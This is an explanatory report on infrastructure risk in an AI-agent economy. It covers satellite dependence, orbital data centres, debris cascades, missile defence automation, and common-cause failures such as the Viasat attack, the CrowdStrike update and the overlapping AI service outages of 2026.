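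Both studies assumed that a lorry driver without satellite navigation could still read road signs and that a harbour pilot could still look out of the window, so neither figure is a good guide to an economy run by AI agents. If companies replace those people with machines that need satellite positioning, an outage will cost more even though the satellites are no more likely to fail.

### The speed cap on Ukraine's drones

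The US government provides GPS signals for free, but much of the world's satellite communication now runs through a private company, SpaceX. The company has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). Most carry its Starlink internet service. Starshield, a more secure version for governments, runs over the same network.

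On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield terminals lost their connection when moving quickly. The terminals still worked at lower speeds, but the limit mattered because Ukraine mounts them on drones. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives thresholds of 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the drone and the unit. By the next day the limit had settled at about 160 km/h. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the limit lasted ten days and returned in November.

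Some of Ukraine's most-used drones could then fly only half as fast as before. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptor drones could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which were reaching electrical substations. Ukraine's prime minister, quoted in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 of the jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August.

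On 27 November, two Ukrainian military sources said the cap applied only over Russian-occupied land, where it had caused heavy drone losses and forced the army to cancel some missions (Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). This does not fully match Zelensky's account, because interceptors defending a substation mostly fly over land Ukraine holds. The cap may have changed during the month, or one of the accounts may be incomplete.

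Nobody has accepted responsibility. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, which does not rule out a request from someone else in the White House. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. Zelensky said SpaceX later denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports several of these accounts, along with US senator Thom Tillis's plan to ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

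A technical fault could plausibly explain the first night. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that ordinary Starlink terminals in the war zone already cut out at a little over 70 km/h, under a measure introduced after SpaceX blocked Russian forces from using the service. Ukrainian military accounts were exempt. If the exemption lapsed, whether by order or by mistake, drones would lose contact at about the speeds that units first reported. But a mistake does not easily explain why the cap returned three weeks later and, if the military sources are right, followed the front line.

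Whoever was responsible, the case shows how precisely an operator can withdraw a satellite service. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it sent a letter and the models went offline for everyone. By contrast, SpaceX can restrict service by account, place and speed, so it can weaken one kind of operation while leaving the rest of a country's internet running. That makes pressure easier to apply and to deny.

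Paying for the service did not give Ukraine's allies control over it. Germany reportedly funds the Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027. *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that security chiefs in the space industry responded to the disruption by calling for clear service terms and sovereign control. Clear terms would help if the operator made the decision to disrupt service, but a contract with a company offers little protection from the company's own government. A sovereign network would offer that protection, but building one takes years, as Europe learned with Galileo.

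### Plans for data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre is a solar-powered satellite, or group of satellites, that does large-scale computing. Shi and Christensen (2026) of Secure World Foundation, which promotes the safe use of space, list the known plans in *To ODC or not to ODC*.

| Developer | Country | Planned satellites | Planned altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | United States | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km |
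| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 | 600–850 km |
| Blue Origin | United States | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km |
| Cowboy Space | United States | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km |
| Google and Planet | United States | 81 | About 650 km |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 | 700–800 km |

For comparison, about 15,000 active satellites were in orbit in May 2026.

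On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, to operate a constellation of data centres in orbit (FCC public notice, 2026). On 25 November the FCC approved part of the plan, now called Starmind, and deferred the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

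The permission covers far more satellites than SpaceX may ever build. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, a tenth of the million by 2035 and half by November 2038, with a final deadline of November 2040, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. The authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all, according to Newsweek. The company originally sought 42,000 satellites for Starlink and has launched about a quarter of them. At its 2025 pace of roughly 2,500 satellites a year, launching a million would take 400 years. A company also has good reason to request more satellites than it needs, because a large permit costs little compared with a second application.

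SpaceX has been more cautious about orbital data centres with investors than with the regulator. Shi and Christensen point out that the company's stock market filing describes them as an early-stage idea that depends on unproven technology and may not be commercially viable.

China's plans are much smaller, but some of the hardware is already working. The Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, has 12 satellites in operation and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit. Beijing Orbital Twilight plans only 16 satellites but reportedly has access to $8.4 billion in credit, so it probably has larger plans. The American company Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite with a single Nvidia chip in 2025. Neither country has anything in orbit that could replace even a small data centre on the ground.

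### Why compute in orbit

In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX bases its argument to the regulator on abundant sunlight and on cooling by radiating heat into space. The most thorough independent assessment is *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night around the Earth, stays in sunlight almost all the time. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night. Developers of orbital data centres also avoid the wait for a grid connection, which can take five years in parts of the United States, and the local opposition that has delayed many projects on the ground. They also need fewer permits,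 because one licence can cover thousands of satellites, while each ground site needs its own.

The price of reaching orbit decides whether this is worthwhile. Forethought compares the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years, assuming the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case:

| Where | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
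| Ground | Own solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $100 a kilogram, lighter equipment | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $50 a kilogram, much lighter equipment | $30.3 billion |

Launching costs about $1,500 a kilogram today. Getting to $100 depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. If a Starship costs $90 million to build, and both stages fly ten times with another $5 million of work per flight, each launch costs $14 million, or about $93 a kilogram for a 150-tonne load. When Forethought published its assessment in May 2026, SpaceX had caught and reflown the lower stage but never reused the upper one, whose heat shield has to survive more than 1,400°C.

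### Heat, radiation and repairs

Many people assume that overheating rules out data centres in space, because there is no air to carry the heat away. A satellite can only radiate it. The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴,

where A is its area, T its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant, and ε a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. Because of the fourth power, a slightly warmer panel sheds a lot more heat. After allowing for sunlight and warmth from the Earth, Forethought calculates that a panel radiating from both sides sheds 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 watts at 40°C. One gigawatt of computing would therefore need about 1.2 square kilometres of panels at 40°C. With light carbon-fibre panels these would weigh roughly 2,800 tonnes, or 19 Starship loads, and account for about 2% of the total cost. Nobody has flown radiators that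 light on such a scale, but the physics allows them.

Repairs are a bigger problem. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while running 16,384 AI chips on the ground, where a technician could replace each broken part. In orbit, a failed chip can't be replaced, and the share of solar panels and radiators that served it is lost too. If 9% of computing capacity is lost each year, about 62% of the original remains after five years (0.91⁵). Forethought includes this loss in its cost estimates, but nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit.

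Radiation seems manageable at an altitude of 550 km. A Google AI chip survived about 20 times the dose it would receive there, with shielding, in five years. Between 800 and 1,000 km, chips might start to degrade within a year or two, and several of the planned constellations extend into that range.

Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Answering users' requests is much easier to spread across satellites because each request is independent. Satellites could therefore handle much of the daily work of AI agents while training stays on the ground.

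Forethought concludes that orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could account for much of the new capacity added in the 2030s. The forecast explicitly assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. A rapid AI-driven transition would increase demand for power and might speed up rocket building, but chips could then run short before launches did. US permits also limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for only about half a gigawatt of orbital computing, which is less than the power of the New Carlisle data centre.

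### Safer from thieves and drones

Orbit protects computers from some of the attacks described earlier. The drones that hit Amazon's Gulf data centres could not have reached a satellite, and a satellite has no on-site staff for a spy to bribe. Forethought judges that stealing a model's weights from orbit would be substantially harder than stealing them from a building. A developer could launch the satellites without the weights, send the weights up by encrypted link and design the system never to send them back.

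This protection starts only once the weights and chips are in orbit. If developers train models on the ground, a thief can steal the weights there. Someone could also tamper with the chips in factories or at launch sites.

Hackers would attack the control centres and ground stations, as Russia did when it disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat network in 2022. A constellation built to one design may be especially vulnerable, since an attacker who can send false commands to one satellite can probably send them to all. Staff also cannot physically disconnect a compromised satellite, as they can a computer on the ground.

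Computing in orbit would also remain subject to government control. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. A foreign company that moved its agents to an American constellation would be as exposed to a US government order as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June. It could also depend on one firm for the rocket, the satellite and the AI model, because SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI.

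### Anti-satellite weapons and jamming

A satellite follows a predictable path that anyone with a good telescope or radar can track, and it has no walls to protect it. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. Moving a data centre into orbit therefore reduces the number of possible attackers but exposes it to the most powerful ones.

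Shooting down a large constellation one satellite at a time would cost the attacker more than the owner. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars and a communications satellite a few million. The gap is smaller for computing satellites, since the chips in each one might cost $9 million. But if each satellite ran 100 kilowatts of equipment, a gigawatt of computing would be spread over 10,000 satellites, and losing 50 would remove only 0.5% of it. One missile could do far more damage to a gigawatt of computing in a single building.

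An attacker who wanted to destroy the whole constellation would look for a weapon that affects many satellites at once, the most extreme being a nuclear explosion in orbit. In 1962 an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime filled near-Earth space with radiation that crippled several of the few satellites then flying. Such an attack would also ruin the attacker's own satellites and those of neutral countries, so it would appeal most to a state with few satellites or little left to lose. High-powered microwaves could disable electronics without leaving debris, and US intelligence believes China is developing them, but an attacker would still have to target the satellites a few at a time.

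Jamming leaves satellites intact but cuts them off from their users. In 2022 SpaceX largely overcame Russian jamming of Starlink in Ukraine with software that switched frequencies. Iran's jamming was more effective in 2026, when it combined GPS spoofing with jamming on several frequencies and caused Starlink to lose more than 80% of the data sent. SpaceX cut the loss to about 10% in some areas but never fully restored the service. Laser links between satellites would be much harder to jam, but most users would still need a radio link to the ground. A regional jammer might cut off only the users the attacker is targeting and leave service elsewhere unaffected.

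### Military customers on civilian satellites

Sharing computers with an army can make a data centre a lawful target, and the same problem is more acute for satellites. Starshield uses the Starlink constellation as its backbone, so one satellite may carry military drone commands and school lessons at the same time. A Russian diplomat told a UN committee in October 2022 that "quasi-civilian" satellites could be a legitimate target for retaliation. Russia has jammed Starlink but has not shot down any of its satellites.

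Computing in orbit would extend the problem from communications to data processing. Suppose a constellation processes spy satellite images for one army and also runs the AI agents that order stock for supermarkets in 40 countries. On the ground, a cloud company can give the army its own building in a remote place. It can't isolate military satellites in low orbit this way, because each one circles the planet about every 95 minutes. The operator could reserve certain satellites for military work and disclose which ones, but an army would be unlikely to agree because this would identify them as targets.

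### Why crowding raises the risk of collision

A collision needs two objects, so the danger depends on the number of pairs. Among n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 4,950 pairs for 100 objects and 19,900 for 200, so twice the objects means about four times the opportunities to collide. If uncontrolled objects fly in random directions through a shell of space, the expected number of collisions a year is roughly

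½n² × A × v / V,

where A is the area within which two objects hit each other, v is their relative speed, here the distance covered in a year, and V is the volume of the shell.

If 10,000 dead satellites, each 10 metres across, were orbiting between 500 and 1,000 km up at a relative speed of 10 km a second, they would collide about 15 times a year. With 5,000 satellites, there would be about four collisions a year.

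Working satellites can avoid one another, so the square rule applies most directly to dead ones and debris. But even a very reliable constellation produces dead satellites if it is large enough. Shi and Christensen warn that limits which look strict for a single satellite add up across tens of thousands. Applying the three limits they mention to each planned constellation gives the following totals for one generation of satellites:

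| | Dead satellites left in orbit, if 99% come down as planned | Collisions, at 1 per 1,000 satellites | People hurt by falling debris, at 1 per 10,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Starcloud | 880 | 88 | 9 |
| Blue Origin | 516 | 52 | 5 |

These results assume that an operator only just meets the limits, and a good operator should do much better. SpaceX has had no confirmed satellite failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of operating Starlink. That record is excellent, but at 95% confidence it is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about one per 9,000 satellite-years, or some 110 failures a year in a constellation of a million. The planned satellites would also be easier to hit because they are far larger than Starlink's.

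### How a debris cascade works

Two satellites that collide at 10 km a second break into thousands of pieces, each of which can destroy another satellite. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, Iridium 33, and left about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. A Chinese missile test in 2007 left more than 3,000.

The American scientist Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described in 1978 how such collisions could feed on themselves. In a simplified version of their argument, the number of uncontrolled objects, N, changes each year by

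new objects left by launches − N/τ + kN².

If there are N objects in orbit, air resistance removes N/τ of them a year, where τ is the average time an object takes to fall out of orbit. Collisions add kN² objects a year, where k depends on how likely two objects are to collide and how many fragments a collision leaves. Once N is greater than 1/(kτ), collisions add debris faster than the air removes it, and the total keeps growing even without new launches.

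An object at 500 km falls out of orbit within a few years, but one at 1,000 km can stay up for centuries. If the orbital lifetime τ is 5 years at 500 km and 500 years at 1,000 km, a cascade can start with a hundredth as many objects at the higher altitude. In January 2026 SpaceX announced that it would lower its Starlink satellites from about 550 km to 480 km over the year to improve safety, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites*.

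Forethought suggests that operators could relieve crowding by using slightly higher orbits. That looks like a mistake above about 800 km, where debris lasts much longer and, by Forethought's own figures, radiation wears chips out sooner. Other operators also want the low orbits that suit computing best.

A cascade of collisions would probably take decades, and it would make some orbits too expensive or dangerous to use long before it closed them completely. An attacker could speed it up by deliberately scattering debris. A state that depended little on satellites might see the threat of doing so as a way to deter a state whose economy relied on them, because it would have less to lose itself.

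The constellations raise concerns beyond collisions. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society are concerned about re-entering satellites polluting the atmosphere and about interference with telescopes. NASA warned that Starcloud's laser links might blind the star trackers that other spacecraft use to tell which way they are pointing. In a crisis, the owner of a blinded military satellite might reasonably mistake such an accident for an attack.

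### Automated collision avoidance

Starlink satellites already manoeuvre autonomously to avoid collisions. They do this more than 300,000 times a year, mostly as a precaution against a very small risk.

Collision warnings often arrive hours or days ahead, so a person has time to check any one manoeuvre, but a million satellites would make too many for people to review. At the present rate of up to 40 manoeuvres per satellite a year, they would make up to 40 million a year, or more than one a second. The rate could be higher, because each satellite would have more neighbours to avoid.

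The collision-avoidance software works well when one company controls both satellites. Problems are more likely when the satellites have different operators, because two satellites that dodge independently can move into each other's path. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite after a fault in SpaceX's alert system kept SpaceX staff from seeing a message about the growing risk. Coordinating by email was barely adequate then and would be inadequate for several constellations of the size now planned. Their operators would need a shared rule about who gives way, as ships have, and an automatic way to announce each move.

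Every system of this kind also depends on knowing where objects in orbit are. A severe solar storm heats the upper atmosphere, which increases drag and shifts thousands of orbits at once, while radiation may also be disrupting electronics. In February 2022 a moderate storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites from a low temporary orbit, though those in their normal orbits withstood it. A storm severe enough to stop operators from sending commands for several days would be much more dangerous in a crowded orbit, because satellites would drift without maneuvering to avoid collisions.

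### Golden Dome

Missile defence leaves people even less time to act. Golden Dome, the shield that President Trump announced in 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that hit enemy missiles while their engines are still burning. At that stage a missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, but a modern solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes.

Suppose sensors need one minute to detect the missile and work out its path, and an interceptor travels at 5 km a second. If the interceptor leaves as soon as they finish, it has two minutes to fly and can reach a missile 600 km away. If an officer takes a minute to approve the shot, it can reach only one 300 km away. Each interceptor then covers a quarter of the area, so the shield needs about four times as many in orbit to guarantee that one is close enough.

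Allowing one minute for human judgement could therefore quadruple the size of the system. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that orbital interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, so the temptation to eliminate that minute would be strong. The obvious compromise is for a president to authorise automatic firing beforehand, perhaps only during a crisis or only over certain countries.

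A false alarm that fired interceptors would be less disastrous than one that launched nuclear missiles, since an interceptor fired at nothing burns up or flies on harmlessly. But the software would have to distinguish missiles from rockets carrying satellites. In Forethought's fastest scenario, SpaceX alone makes more than 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day, and China would presumably have its own. Shooting down a Chinese rocket carrying computers by mistake could start the war that the shield is supposed to prevent. Governments could reduce that risk by giving notice of every launch and programming the interceptors to ignore announced ones, though an attacker might then disguise a missile as an announced launch.

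A missile shield in orbit also gives rivals a new reason to strike early. If China or Russia expected the interceptors to weaken its nuclear deterrent, it might attack them before the system was complete. The interceptors would fly low, near the orbits that data centres would use, so debris from an attack would endanger the data centres too.

### Treating space systems as critical infrastructure

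Some American lawmakers and security experts want the government to designate space systems as critical infrastructure, the official category for services a country cannot do without. Space was not among the 16 sectors on the US list when the government renewed it in 2024. The list covers satellites only indirectly, through sectors such as communications and defence. Britain counts space as a separate sector, and the European Union's cyber security rules cover operators of ground stations.

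Supporters argue that designation would give one agency clear responsibility for the whole system, from the factory to the ground station, and make it easier for companies to share warnings. Opponents fear more rules for young companies and point out that existing sectors already cover much of the equipment. Designation alone would not require anyone to install a better clock or encrypt a command link. Congress or a regulator would have to add those requirements, but the United States has been moving towards faster licensing with fewer conditions.

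For timing, the most useful rule would apply to the customers rather than the satellite operators. A regulator could require mobile networks, power companies and automated ports to prove once a year that they can work without a satellite signal for a set number of days. The test would cost little compared with an outage that costs $1 billion a day, and it would protect equally well against jamming, solar storms and mistakes like the one in 2016.

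## Failures that spread from one domain to another

A cyber security agency, an energy regulator and a space agency could each keep an accurate list of its own risks, and the three lists together would still understate the danger. Suppose an automated port reaches its distant data centre by fibre cable and by satellite. If one link fails, the port moves its traffic to the other and loses perhaps $20,000 a day because service is slower. If both fail, it loses all its business, worth $2 million a day. One agency lists the cable failure and another lists the satellite failure, each as a loss of $20,000 a day, but neither lists the $2 million daily loss that would follow if both links failed together.

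The port could lose both links through a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. For example, if the satellite link fails and all its traffic moves to the cable, the overload could bring down the cable's equipment too. The port could also lose both links through a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as a substation that powers both the cable station and the satellite ground station. Spare capacity on the cable would prevent the cascade but would not help if the substation failed. Protecting against that would require separate power supplies for the two stations.

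### The chance that both links fail

If each link fails in 1% of years and the failures are independent, both fail in the same year with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. That is one year in 10,000. Now suppose they share a substation that fails in 0.5% of years. If p is the chance that a link fails by itself and s is the chance that the substation fails, then

chance that both fail = s + (1 − s)p² = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.51%.

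The port now loses both links about once in 200 years, roughly fifty times as often as before, even though the substation is more reliable than either link.

| Number of links | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared substation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

A third independent link cuts the risk a hundredfold, but with a shared substation it makes almost no difference.

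The factor of fifty is much too low for short outages, because two links that fail in the same year will usually fail months apart, so one still works while the other is down. If every outage lasts one day, independent outages overlap in about one year in 1.8 million. The shared substation makes an overlap roughly 9,000 times more likely.

### Three AI services down at once

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all began having faults within 80 minutes of each other. Errors began at about 13:23 UTC for Claude and 13:30 for Grok, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. A routing error then kept some users out of ChatGPT from 14:43 to 15:17. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Claude recovered by 16:16 and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

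Published uptime figures give a rough idea of how unusual this overlap was. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If their outages were independent, both services would be down together for less than three minutes every 90 days, and would take about three years to accumulate the 34 minutes of overlap on 3 September. The overlap could therefore be a coincidence, especially if both services tend to fail at busy times of day.

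The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and nobody has confirmed a link. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's problems to a routing error, which does not suggest a cascade, although people locked out of Claude and Grok could conceivably have overloaded ChatGPT.

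A company that buys AI from two developers in case one fails could therefore still depend on a single data center. To find out, it would have to ask both developers where they run their models.

### The attack on Viasat

The American company Viasat provides internet service across Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers cut off tens of thousands of modems without attacking the satellite itself.

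According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got into the network through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from elsewhere. They then moved to the part of the network that controlled customers' modems and sent genuine management commands to many of the modems, overwriting data they needed to connect. Meanwhile, other modems in Ukraine were flooding the network with malicious traffic. Large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes, starting at about 4:15 a.m. UTC.

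The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack on Viasat's network to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and says it disrupted Ukrainian military communications at the start of the war. The network also served wind farms. According to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022), the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Enercon later called this collateral damage.

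The failure spread from a computer network to a satellite service and then to machines on the ground, but it did not cause a blackout. Enercon said in a statement carried by the trade site Evwind that the turbines had kept running in automatic mode. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output if necessary, but the service teams could no longer detect and diagnose faults remotely.

Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but reconnecting the turbines took much longer because technicians had to replace damaged equipment at one wind farm after another. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 618 wind farms were still cut off on 22 March. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, more than 95% of the turbines were back online. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* adds that many wind farms had no backup link.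 Enercon reconnected some of them through the mobile phone network.

A large AI provider has a similar weakness if one set of controls reaches all its customers. An intruder who took over those controls could change the instructions of thousands of companies' agents at once. A lost connection would also leave those companies worse off than the wind farms, where each turbine had its own controller on site. A company whose agent runs in a distant data centre cannot use it when the connection fails, and has no substitute unless it keeps a simpler system of its own.

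### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that runs inside the kernel of the Windows operating system and watches for attacks. At 4:09 a.m. UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a routine update that crashed the computers receiving it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had affected 8.5 million computers by then.

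CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update whose detection rules were written for 21 inputs, although Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never had to read that input. One of the new rules required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

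CrowdStrike had a second program to check updates before release, but that program also assumed there would be 21 items. Its tests had missed the fault for months because they too accepted anything in the last position. Trying the update on a small group of customers first would have limited the damage from any fault, but the company did not do so.

The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers, but many of them ran essential services. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, including all the airlines on the list, and cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports detectable disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. About 58% of the disrupted hospital services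 recovered within six hours, while about 8% were out for more than 48.

Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed. Staff had to fix them one by one unless they could automate the work, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of the computers running Falcon on Windows were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

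Some companies recovered from the same fault much faster than others. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while United cancelled nearly 1,500 flights.

This was a common-cause failure, and an economy that relied on a few AI models could suffer one like it. If hospitals, airlines and banks all used agents built on the same model, a bad update could affect them all at once. If a company used a second copy of the model to check the first one's work, the copy could easily share the error, as CrowdStrike's checking program did. A model from another developer would be a better check, though it may make some of the same mistakes if it was trained on much the same text.

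A bad update to an AI model could also be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers. An agent that starts approving a few invoices it should reject might go unnoticed for weeks. But customers whose computers still work can switch to another developer's model if they have prepared for it, while CrowdStrike's customers had to get their computers started before they could switch to anything.

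### A hypothetical chain from orbit to the port

The following chain of events is invented. It runs from orbit through communications networks to the automated port, and then back to the networks.

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| 1. Faulty data makes navigation satellites broadcast the wrong time. | Yes, in January 2016. |
| 2. Mobile phone masts around the port fall out of step and interfere with one another. | Partly. Telecoms equipment raised alarms in 2016, but there was no general collapse of mobile networks. |
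| 3. The port's driverless vehicles lose their data connection and stop. | Not from a timing fault, as far as is publicly known. Malware halted container terminals run by the shipping company Maersk in 2017. |
| 4. Shipping companies' AI agents, all built on one model, send their ships to the same neighbouring port and overwhelm it. | Conjecture. Trading programs reacted to one another in the 2010 flash crash. |
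| 5. The agents keep retrying failed bookings, which overloads the AI provider and stops agents in hospitals. | Conjecture. Repeated requests have overloaded ordinary online services. |
| 6. Spare parts for the phone masts are stuck in containers at the port, so repairs take longer. | Conjecture. |

A story like this can seem more likely than it is, because each step follows naturally from the last. If the satellite fault happens and each of the five later steps has a 30% chance of following, the whole chain has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But other faults could start other chains. If a hundred such faults happened and their chains were independent, the chance that at least one chain would run to the end is about 22%. The 30% is only an illustration, and nobody has the data to measure the real figure.

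One reliable barrier is enough to stop this chain. A good clock at each mast could stop it at the second step by rejecting a sudden jump in satellite time. A trained yard crew could keep some cargo moving after the third step. The fourth step is the hardest to prevent because it is sensible for each shipping company to divert its ship, and no company can see what the others' agents are about to do.

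### Infrastructure that matters to the whole world

Governments usually decide which infrastructure is critical country by country. Kallenborn and Willis, in *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, argue that this misses a separate class of systems, whose loss would do serious harm to many countries in several regions. They describe three ways in which infrastructure can become globally critical:

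- It works as one global system, like GPS, the undersea cable network or SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments.
- It provides a service that is hard to replace, like the Svalbard seed vault in Norway, which stores seeds from food crops around the world.
- It is a chokepoint in a larger system, like the Suez Canal, Taiwan's chip factories or the few mines that produce ultra-pure quartz.

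How critical a system is depends on how intense, widespread and long-lasting the harm from a disruption would be. Kallenborn and Willis point out that a complete loss of GPS might not matter if it lasted a fraction of a second, while a permanent 25% cut in the capacity of the Suez or Panama Canal could do immense economic damage.

A country that depends on shared infrastructure often has no legal power over it. It can inspect its own power stations, but it has to persuade Egypt to protect the Suez Canal. Shared dependence may also discourage attacks. Russia could hurt American trade by closing the Panama Canal, but Russian ships use it too. This would not deter extremists who want society to collapse.

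Kallenborn and Willis offer a framework and a list of examples but do not estimate how often such systems fail. They warn that simultaneous disruptions could combine in uncertain ways, and they want analysts to study hazards that hit several systems at once. Their table of examples includes no AI developer or cloud company. A leading AI provider would probably not have met their definition in September 2026, when a failure of a few hours was mostly a nuisance. It would meet the definition if ports, hospitals and banks on several continents could no longer work without it.

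### Whether recovery takes days or months

One objection to these warnings is that large systems have usually recovered within days, though some cases support this only partly. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, it held up an estimated $9.6 billion of trade a day, but salvage crews freed it after six days, and most of that trade was delayed rather than lost.

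| Event | Quickest recovery | Slowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI outages, September 2026 | About half an hour for ChatGPT's routing error | About three and a half hours for some Grok services |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Within six hours for most affected hospital services | Ten days for about 99% of computers to be back |
| Viasat, 2022 | Several days for the network | Eight weeks for 95% of Enercon's turbines |
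| Gulf data centre strikes, 2026 | Days or less for customers with usable copies elsewhere | Months for the buildings, and never for some data |

Recovery was fast when the equipment survived and someone could repair it remotely. It took weeks when technicians had to travel, and months when buildings had to be rebuilt during a war. An enemy can also attack again during the repairs. Steinbrecher notes in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* that Viasat was still fending off attempts to interfere with its service five weeks after the first attack.

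In most of these cases, help also came from people whose own systems still worked. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to assist CrowdStrike's customers, and more than 99% of Windows computers were unaffected. Past recoveries are weaker evidence about an economy in which repairers depend on the same AI as everyone else, because a failure could also disable the repairers' tools.

### Whether automation would speed up repairs

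The CrowdStrike outage gives a rough way to estimate what automation would do. If each of the 8.5 million affected computers had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours. The number of technicians below is invented.

| Who does the repairs | Hours of work for each technician |
|---|---|
| 100,000 technicians, without AI | 21 |
| 100,000 technicians, with AI repairing 90% of the computers | 2 |
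| 10,000 technicians, with AI repairing 90% of the computers | 21 |
| 10,000 technicians, when the AI has failed too | 213 |

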